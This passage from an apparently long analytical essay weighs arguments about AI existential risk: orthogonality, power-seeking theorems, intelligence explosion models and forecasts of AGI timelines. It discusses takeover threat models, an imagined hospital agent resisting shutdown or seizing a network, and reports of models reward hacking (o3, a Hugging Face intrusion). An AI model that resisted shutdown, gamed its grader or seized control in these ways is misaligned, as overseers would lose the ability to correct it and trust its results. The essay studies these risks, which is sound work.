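Müller and Cannon take the singularity claim to be about general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human mental abilities. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* likewise defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every area of interest. People can ask whether a goal is worth pursuing and give it up if it isn't, so a system that outperformed them at everything could presumably do this too. The orthogonality thesis, however, is about instrumental intelligence, which is only skill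 at finding means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example. The argument therefore shifts from general to instrumental intelligence.

The table shows their difficulty with keeping to one meaning.

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Would a superintelligent AI escape human control? | Could it have any final goal? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Plausibly, because it would outperform people at everything | Doubtful, because it could reflect on its goals and revise them |
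| Instrumental | Doubtful, because it might never look beyond its task | Yes, because it takes its goal as given |

An army illustrates the difference. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders, while the commander has to keep asking which goals matter and may give up a battle to win the war. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is like a very good foot soldier. It plays better than any person, but it poses no threat because it can't reason about anything beyond the board.

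To become dangerous, a Go program would have to start thinking about its electricity supply and the people who might cut it off. People who warn of existential risk imagine that such a system could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but apparently not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this limit on its thinking arbitrary.

Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. One is to say that no goal is better than any other, so the system has nothing to discover by reflecting. But then people who fear extinction can call it bad only by their own standards, and Müller and Cannon say they should admit this. The other is to say that the system might realise its goal was wrong and still not be moved to change it. Müller and Cannon think this needs a good deal of argument. They conclude that the usual case for existential risk is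 unsound, but accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very serious, perhaps even catastrophic, damage.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal. But it would need a standard for comparing goals, and the only one it has is its present goal. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider preserving ecosystems instead. It would choose between the two goals by which leads to more paperclips, and would nearly always keep the one it has.

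In exceptional cases, a paperclip maker would change its goal. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it found, but offer to maintain 10^17 paperclips if the paperclip maker adopted the more powerful AI's goal. The paperclip maker would then switch because that would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström also thinks that Müller and Cannon's question about which thoughts a system could have is ambiguous. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them, but it might not conclude that it is. Greater intelligence makes a system less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, and the claim about promises may also be false if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go". If "better" means "causes less suffering", the system may agree with the claim but carry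 on as before, because it doesn't care about suffering.

This reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any agent that knows them will act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true but can't rule it out. He also admits that his argument is partly circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. Even if all three claims were true, people would be safe only if the moral truths favoured human survival. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

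Bostrom tries to avoid depending on the answer. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. This may be irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning. Similarly, an AI might lack whatever makes moral truths persuasive and still be very good at achieving its goals.

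### Testing both sides

Häggström's reply works best for agents built like AIXI, whose standard of success doesn't change as they think. People are generally intelligent without having such a clear final goal. Häggström suggests that their flexibility comes from confusion about what they want, but trained models may be more like people than like AIXI. Nobody knows, for instance, whether o3's reward-seeking amounts to a lasting goal.

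If a model has no fixed final goal, its goals could change as it thinks, but Müller and Cannon would still have to show that the goals would improve. Häggström credits Armstrong with an intermediate possibility, in which reflection leads to one of several stable goals depending on where the system starts. Developers would then need to start their systems close enough to a good goal for reflection to lead there.

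Müller and Cannon's doubt that an instrumental system would look beyond its task has become harder to maintain since 2021. When models hacked into Hugging Face to get a high score, they went well outside their task, apparently without deciding that the score was unimportant.

The argument can be restated with "intelligence" meaning instrumental skill throughout, provided that the skill covers everything that matters for control, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers:

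- Developers may build systems with far more of this skill than people have, and people may be unable to stop them.
- Such a system may have a final goal that conflicts with what people want, and keep it after thinking it over.
- Taking control from people would help with most such goals, and the system may care too little about the harm to hold back.
- So such a system may take control from people.

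This version of the argument now uses one meaning of intelligence throughout, but it is longer because it needs separate claims about whether the system keeps its goal and how much weight it gives to avoiding harm. The orthogonality thesis is only that a bad goal is possible, so it doesn't show how likely either claim is to be true.

The argument can also be made without the word "intelligence". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a version by Joe Carlsmith that refers to "powerful and agentic" systems instead. In Carlsmith's argument, developers will be able to build such systems by 2070 and will have strong incentives to do so. Systems with the wrong goals will be much easier to build than systems with the right ones, and will still look attractive enough to use. Carlsmith's argument concludes that some of these systems will seek power over people,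 and that this power-seeking will grow until people lose control entirely, resulting in an existential catastrophe. Müller and Cannon's objection doesn't apply to this version, but someone convinced by their point about reflection could still doubt that the systems would seek power.

### Russell and Mitchell

Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had a similar disagreement on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021. Russell argued for the motion that the quest for true AI is "one of the great existential risks of our ...", and Mitchell argued against it (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021).

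According to a report by the Computing Community Consortium, Russell illustrates his objection to giving machines a fixed objective with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his family. Mitchell replied that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean by an incomplete instruction. In Mitchell's view, a machine that used up all the energy in the universe on some simple task would lack common sense that even people have, so nobody should call its intelligence superhuman.

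A system can understand what people intend without being motivated to do it. A con artist, for example, has to understand what a victim wants, and uses that knowledge against the victim. The hospital agent might likewise know that the staff want to keep the damaged records it deletes. Russell's argument requires only that such a system be possible. The patients would lose their records even if Mitchell declined to call the system truly intelligent.

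Thorstad gave OpenAI's GPT-4o one of Russell's imagined examples, in which an AI gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. GPT-4o refused to consider this and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that a model can understand the intention behind a carelessly worded goal, which supports Mitchell's prediction about understanding. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do with real power, since a model can know what its developers want and still pursue a high score from its grader instead, as o3 did.

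Mitchell's position goes beyond the use of a word. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, Mitchell (2019) predicts that a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals together with its other abilities by living in human society, and that common sense, values and social judgment would then restrain it. She says she can't prove this. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) cites research in psychology and neuroscience suggesting that human reasoning is closely linked to emotion and the body.

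This is good evidence that people can't separate their intelligence from their values, but machines have a different history. Mitchell also doubted that a machine could be as flexible as a person while keeping a computer's speed and precision. Current models seem to have achieved much of this combination, judging by GPT-6 Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also rejects the orthogonality thesis, on the grounds that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. Something like this may be true of AI, since reinforcement learning shapes a model's abilities and motives at the same time. But that would only show that intelligent systems have values of some kind. A model whose motives came from getting high scores from a grader could still have values people object to.

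### Three outcomes against one

It is easy to think of individual goals that power would help with. To show that power would help with most goals, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about agents that always choose as well as possible.

Suppose an agent has finished its work at a hospital. It can let the staff shut it down, or it can stay on and run one of the pharmacy, the laboratory or the car park. If each of these four outcomes is given a random reward, each is equally likely to have the highest, so staying on is the better choice three times in four.

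The same result holds for any four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes, and in 18 of these the highest reward goes to an outcome that requires staying on.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. If the rewards in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the single outcome is worth 0.5 on average and the best of the other three is worth 0.75, so staying on gives the agent more power.

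The theorem applies when the options after one choice include a copy of the options after another. For any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the choice with more options as favour the other. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), shows that the tendency strengthens as the number of options grows. In one small environment, it raises the minimum share of rearrangements that favour avoiding shutdown from half to three quarters. It suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, where a living player has thousands of options, perhaps only one set of rewards in a million would make it best to die immediately.

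### What the theorem assumes

The proof covers a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see. Real systems rarely choose perfectly and usually can't see everything, though Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over.

The agent also has to look ahead. Suppose staying on begins with an hour of waiting. An agent that cares only about its next reward will compare that hour with being off, so the three later outcomes won't affect its choice.

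The most disputed assumption is about goals. "Most" here means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally. But developers don't assign rewards at random, and may deliberately give a high reward for shutting down on request. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, so knowing what it would do under rearranged rewards does little to help predict its behaviour. If it values being off at 10 and every other outcome at less than 10, it will let the staff shut it down.

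Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. They say that someone who knows nothing else about a reward function should expect it to favour seeking power under the theorem's conditions. Developers know more than that because they choose the training, but they can't be sure which goal it will produce. They therefore need evidence about how often training that aims at a safe goal produces one that favours resisting shutdown.

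Thorstad's other objection is that the count of outcomes is easy to manipulate. Suppose the hospital replaces the single "off" outcome with nine harmless ones, in each of which the agent stays inside a closed program and counts sheep in a different way. There are now twelve outcomes, and the sheep-counting program contains the best one three times in four. Thorstad calls his version of this program Dreamland. If agents would choose it, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would treat all nine outcomes as much the same as being off, counting outcomes was already a poor guide to what they would choose. The result depends on how one divides the outcomes, much as the Legg-Hutter score depends on the reference machine.

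A defender of instrumental convergence can drop the counting argument and return to Omohundro's reasoning. People mostly give agents goals that concern the outside world, such as moving records or curing patients, and an agent counting sheep can't do much to achieve them. This argument seems stronger than the theorem, but it relies on facts about agents' actual goals, which the theorem was meant to do without.

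### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek it, and that they would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Evidence for one claim isn't enough to establish the next. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

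The same comparison applies to an AI. Suppose an agent values finishing a transfer of records at 100 points and has a 95% chance of success. Taking over the hospital's network would raise the chance to 99%, an expected gain of 4 points. The agent will leave the network alone if it counts the harm to the hospital as a loss of more than 4 points, but if it doesn't count the harm at all, even a tiny gain will be enough for it to take over, as with Bostrom's 32 paperclips.

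The argument therefore depends on how far an AI's values would differ from what people want. Thorstad says a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals, but nobody would need to fear it. He thinks the known cases of training gone wrong are far smaller in scale than a catastrophe would require, and that many involve very simple systems. The o3 experiments involved a much more capable model, but its broken promises were also far less extreme than seeking permanent control over humanity.

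Thorstad also reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. Gallow points out that disempowering people could close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent that wants new music might do better in a world full of musicians. A defender of the power-seeking case can reply that an agent could control people without getting rid of them, and might value their company much less than freedom from interference. Turner and colleagues concede that they can't yet say formally when seeking power would disempower others, and only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

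### Convergence under the other definitions

If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, part of instrumental convergence is true by definition. An agent that can gain power, and would achieve its goals better by doing so, counts as less intelligent if it doesn't. Whether this makes AI dangerous depends on how often real agents have goals that power would help them achieve, and on whether they also value the things that seeking power would damage.

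Under the prediction definition, greater intelligence gives a system no reason to seek power. The imagined text predictor has no goals, so electricity and survival would not help it achieve anything it wants. *The content intelligence* (Holl, 2024), which defines intelligence only in terms of information processing, concludes that AI without goals assigned by people would not inherently threaten humanity. But people do assign goals to AI systems. The argument from better prediction to instrumental convergence needs the further premise that someone will use the predictor in an agent with long-term goals. Better prediction would then help that agent foresee who might turn it off and what would prevent this.

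The threat from a predictor that imitates a harmful character doesn't depend on instrumental convergence, since the character might seek power only because similar characters do in the training text.

Under the skill-acquisition definition, an intelligent system can learn a new task quickly, but the task and the measure of success come from outside the system. It has no reason to keep running after the task ends unless it also has a goal that outlasts the task. If it does have such a goal, its fast learning makes instrumental convergence more worrying, because it might learn how to prevent a shutdown before the staff noticed it trying.

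## Can intelligence improve itself quickly?

The danger from a power-seeking system depends partly on how much warning people get. If AI took decades to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, developers could study each generation before building the next. A takeoff lasting a few months would leave them little time to notice problems.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a fast takeoff in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

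This is a reason to expect improvement to continue, but it could still be slow. Each new machine might be only slightly better than the last, or take longer to design. Yudkowsky restated the question in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) in terms of returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI uses its ability to think to improve AI, which increases that ability, and the outcome depends on the size of the increase. He has compared this to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each atom that splits causes, on average, slightly fewer than one other to split, and grows if it causes slightly more than one.

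Part of Yudkowsky's evidence for good returns comes from evolution. Human brains are only about three or four times the size of chimpanzees' but can do far more, so evolution doesn't seem to have met sharply diminishing returns. But those brains didn't redesign themselves, so this is only indirect evidence about a system that does.

### A simple growth model

A common way to make the question precise is the formula

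dI/dt = I^r,

where I is intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is growing, and r says how strongly present intelligence speeds up further improvement. The table starts each system at an intelligence of 1.

| r | After 0.5 years | After 0.9 years | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4 | 36 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | infinite since year 1 | |

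With r at 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the one before, so growth is slower than exponential. With r at 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. With r at 2, the first doubling takes six months, the second three months, and the third six weeks, so infinitely many doublings fit into one year. Any r above 1 also produces infinitely many doublings in a finite time. If r is 1.1, for example, they take ten years.

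Real growth cannot become infinite, so if r is above 1, growth keeps speeding up until something outside the formula stops it, such as a shortage of chips. The formula assumes that r stays constant, but r could fall as researchers use up the easier improvements.

### How the unit changes the curve

If a system's score doubles every year, going from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, it grows exponentially. The base-2 logarithm of that score goes from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it grows linearly. Both are correct descriptions of the same system. The conversion also works in reverse, since raising 2 to the power of a score that grows linearly gives one that grows exponentially.

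METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 50% of the time. Researchers can plot it in hours or as the logarithm of hours. In hours, it curves steeply upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the logarithm, so steady exponential growth in hours appears as a straight line. An exponential curve on its graph would mean that hours were growing as the exponential of an exponential.

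Some changes of unit matter less. If one person measures I and another measures its square, they will disagree about r (a value of 0 becomes 0.5) but always agree on whether r is above 1. Taking the logarithm doesn't hide a runaway either, because if something becomes infinite in a year, so does its logarithm. A percentage score does hide a runaway, since it can't go above 100.

A claim about an explosion therefore needs a unit tied to effects in the world, such as how much sooner a team finishes its work. The AI Futures Project moved toward such a unit in August 2026. It had been using time horizons to forecast when AI would replace human programmers at AI companies. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. They prefer uplift, which is how many times faster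 programmers work with AI. They extrapolate uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. On this scale, going from an uplift of 1.2 to 1.4 is a doubling.

Revenue is another possible measure, and its unit can't be redefined. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth did. Revenue also depends on how quickly customers adopt a product, which can change without any change in the model.

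### Is there one thing to improve?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the word "intelligence" makes an intelligence explosion sound more plausible than it is. His 2011 blog post "The Betterness Explosion" imagines someone who discovers a theory of how to make things better, uses it to improve everything about himself, including his ability to improve the theory, and soon controls the world. Few readers would worry about this, because they don't believe there is a general theory of betterness to discover. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" in Good's argument is a similar label for being better at mental tasks in general. In a 2014 post, "I Still Don't Get Foom", he accepted that machines would eventually beat people at nearly all such tasks. But he doubted that one project could reach that level far ahead of everyone else, since he expects progress to come from many separate tools.

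Critics of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* make a related charge, that the book uses "intelligence" in three senses:

- the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do
- a quantity that can go up or down on a single scale
- skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

Good's step from "better at everything" to "better at designing machines" depends on the first sense of intelligence, a collection of abilities. The growth formula has only one variable, so it depends on the second sense, a single quantity. Critics say that a collection of abilities gives no single quantity to raise. But if intelligence is a single quantity, a system could have a lot of it and still be bad at designing AI, as a person with a very high IQ might be. The third sense, skill at planning, supports the claim that an AI could have almost any goal, but a good planner isn't necessarily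 a good hacker or a persuasive speaker.

The charge of switching between senses of "intelligence" is fair, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Suppose AI research takes two abilities, programming and choosing experiments, and each improves at a rate equal to the level of the other. If both start at 1, both grow exponentially. But if the ability to choose experiments stays at 1, programming improves only linearly. The pluralist's best objection is therefore that the slowest-improving ability may hold back the rest.

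### Brains and their surroundings

Chollet argued along these lines in his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", two years before he published his formula for skill acquisition. He held that a brain is intelligent only in combination with a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not cope well. Most people with exceptionally high IQs achieve nothing exceptional, because their circumstances limit them. Much of what people call human intelligence lies in books, tools and institutions. On this view, an AI that improved only its own "brain" would soon be limited by its body, environment and culture.

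Chollet also pointed out that civilisation already improves itself, since science produces tools that help scientists. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet he thought scientific progress had been roughly linear because discoveries get harder to make and researchers find it harder to keep up with one another's work. This is evidence of diminishing returns, but "linear", like "exponential", is only well defined if progress can be measured, and nobody has a unit for comparing discoveries such as relativity and the structure of DNA.

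Yudkowsky replied the following month that culture alone isn't enough, because a chimpanzee that grows up among people doesn't learn physics. He added that a brain can work far outside the surroundings it is adapted to, since people evolved to survive on the savannah but have travelled to the moon. He has also argued that the history of science is a poor test because scientists' brains stayed much the same throughout, whereas an AI could improve the system doing the research.

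The comparison with chimpanzees shows that better brains can make an enormous difference within the same culture, but not how much a mind already better than ours could gain without new experiments. Language models have also changed this argument. They learn from a large part of what people have written, so they start with much of the culture that Chollet said an isolated AI would lack. They still need laboratories and computers to test new ideas.

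### A takeoff without self-improvement

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects a more sudden takeoff than most of these arguments suggest. In "Foom & Doom" (2025), he argues that language models get their abilities mainly by imitating people, while the brain has a fairly simple method for working things out from experience. He thinks researchers will eventually discover a similar method and that it may run on modest hardware.

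Byrnes expects a brain-like learner to look unimpressive until its designers have almost finished. A language model becomes useful early because it can copy what experts write, but a brain-like learner has little to copy, so it might be no better than a toy until it works well. He guesses that once it does something impressive, superintelligence might take only another 0 to 30 person-years of work. The discovery itself would produce the jump, so the system would not have to improve its own design.

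Byrnes's forecast treats intelligence as efficient learning, and his system resembles the imagined learner that knows almost nothing. The human brain is good evidence that a single method can learn farming, physics and chess, but weaker evidence that researchers will find that method all at once. Hanson would expect them to need many separate discoveries. The contrast with language models has also weakened since 2025, because GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people. But falling loss and rising benchmark scores can't rule out Byrnes's scenario, because they measure systems that already exist.

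### Better algorithms

Most forecasters expect a takeoff to come from AI improving algorithms, the methods used to train and run models. Chip factories take years to build, but an AI could test a better training method on chips a company already owns. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model took 36 days to train, an equally capable model could be trained on the same chips in one day two years later.

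Anthropic's figures also suggest that algorithms matter a great deal. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and credited rapid algorithmic progress. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of this research, even if training runs hardly grow.

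Computing saved is a good unit because needing half as many operations means the same thing at any level. But researchers still have to decide what counts as an equally good model. Ho and colleagues judge this by benchmark scores, which fits the goal-achievement definition. Using loss instead could give a different rate.

"Algorithms" in such estimates can also include better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired each year's published training methods with each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods 3.7 times. The product is about 44 times in six years, or a little less than double each year. That annual rate is far below sixfold, perhaps because the study covered only pretraining and used very small models.

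Size matters because some methods help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why this bears on takeoff. In many models of an explosion, the outcome depends on the ratio

R = growth in algorithmic efficiency / growth in research inputs.

If R is above 1, AI that has taken over the research can set off an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, and if it is below 1, progress fizzles out. (Davidson calls this ratio r, but it isn't the exponent in the earlier formula. In the simplest case, with I as efficiency, that exponent is 2 − 1/R, so both pass 1 together.)

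Past estimates of R may be too high because companies kept buying chips, which made their new methods look better than they would have on the chips they already had. Davidson thinks the error is probably small, because companies are likely to measure algorithmic progress every few months, which gives their training runs little time to grow. Even in his hypothetical example of two models a year apart, a company estimates a gain of about 3 times, when it would have found 2.5 times with training compute held fixed. He wants companies to publish the figures needed to check this.

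### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated by fitting several curves to past results and checking how well each predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures: its capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a combined mathematics score. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the change in the capability index to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast.

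One would expect a pair of straight lines if developers changed their methods once, whereas an intelligence explosion would make the line keep bending upwards. Epoch AI found that several bending curves fitted its data nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the data don't rule out an explosion.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can easily apply RL. Pluralists could cite this as evidence that some abilities sped up rather than intelligence. By the prediction definition, the acceleration came later and was much larger. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times as fast in February 2026.

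### AI research at Anthropic

The most direct evidence for Good's feedback loop comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though under other assumptions about test difficulty the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI caused perhaps 80% of the extra speed, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

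Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

Two critics think the 80% is too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more computers to test their ideas. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

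labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by 46%. If the company also doubles its research computing, the pace of progress doubles, so less than half of the gain comes from AI's labour. Tadepalli also puts AI's real share below half. Even if AI led the company to buy the extra computing, an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips couldn't rely on such purchases.

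*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credits OpenAI's speed-up to AI systems that write code, because they weren't good enough yet. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from RL later. If so, its progress should continue at the new speed, whereas a feedback loop should make it faster still. Another year of scores could help distinguish these explanations, as long as Anthropic doesn't change its methods again.

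### The November 2026 forecast

On 10 November the AI Futures Project used METR's estimates to revise its forecast. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts from this that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

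The table shows what their main methods imply for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the automation of tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

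The methods give similar dates, but they are not independent, because several rely on METR's estimate or on other data from the same company. The second method relies on staff's reports about themselves. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, found such a survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the fact that people struggle to judge how much AI helps them.

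The 1.7 estimate is also uncertain. Under METR's other assumptions, with AI's share still at 80%, the same calculation gives values from about 1.1 to 2.5. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave a probability below 4% of reaching 1.7 by November. Such a surprising result is a reason to doubt both the model, as the group does, and the measurement.

### Where the objections still apply

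Hanson's complaint about betterness is a weak objection to the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher. That forecast concerns one job, so it relies on a definition of intelligence as achieving goals in a narrow set of environments. An employer could recognise success at that job without deciding what intelligence is. The complaint is a stronger objection when forecasters extend their claim to virtually all tasks, because being excellent at training models doesn't by itself make a system good at surgery or diplomacy. They need a further argument, for instance that such a researcher could quickly build specialists in everything else.

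Chollet's objection can now be tested by measurement. Tadepalli's formula represents the limits he expected outside the brain as research computing, and Davidson's ratio represents them as diminishing returns. A laboratory could measure both. It could hold its research computing fixed for six months, let AI do as much of the work as possible, and record how much its algorithms improved each month. Growing monthly gains would be strong evidence for Good's argument, while shrinking gains would support Chollet.

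## How forecast dates change with the definition

In late 2023, AI researchers gave two very different dates for what looks like the same event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

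### Tasks and occupations

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The even-odds date is the year when the average curve crosses 50%.

AI Impacts, which ran the survey, asked 1,714 participants about tasks and a different 774 about occupations, so nobody contradicted themselves. Because it assigned different versions of a question at random, the gap probably doesn't mean that one group was more optimistic to begin with.

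The dates are still hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines could do all of a surgeon's tasks better and more cheaply, they could presumably replace the surgeon. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. They most often named computing and mathematical jobs, a category that includes their own. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have thought about physical work, or about how slowly employers adopt new technology, only when the question mentioned occupations, although both questions told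 them to ignore adoption.

The definition therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, because forecasts also vary with the form of the answer when the definition stays the same. On the task question, people given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance at 17 years away, while those given years and asked for probabilities put it at 34.

But the gap between tasks and occupations has appeared in all three surveys. The table gives the even-odds dates. The 2016 date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported it as 122 years away.

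| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A future survey could ask some people about occupations without first listing jobs. If their forecast date were close to the one for tasks, the list would explain most of the gap.

### The rules of a forecasting question

Earlier surveys had similar trouble. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", deliberately avoiding the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level intelligence". The median date for even odds was 2040. They later thought they should have said whether "most" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.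 They also report that 21 people surveyed at a 2009 conference gave even odds of AI passing an exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-level research by 2045.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts and successful forecasters, uses a more detailed rule. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

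- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms an employee at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The rule compares AI with how well employees performed in 2025, so the standard won't rise as AI makes employees more productive. A footnote in the same article sets a higher standard, the performance of the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

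In April and May 2026 the median expert's date for AGI was 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without the assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Forecasters were asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so they also had to predict how their colleagues would apply the definition.

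LEAP's target is in most ways easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than people, because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. LEAP's experts still gave a later date than AI researchers surveyed in 2023, even after about two and a half more years of rapid progress. The two surveys used different groups of people and combined their answers differently, so we can learn little about either definition by comparing the dates.

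Other rules include tests that LEAP leaves out. One long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus requires a general AI to assemble a model car as well as pass a two-hour Turing test and score well on exams and programming problems. An AI that could do every office job might fail because it couldn't control a robot's hands, while one that passed all four tests might still be unable to run a legal case.

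80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert. It found that every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years, but that no group seemed especially reliable.

### A score for ten abilities

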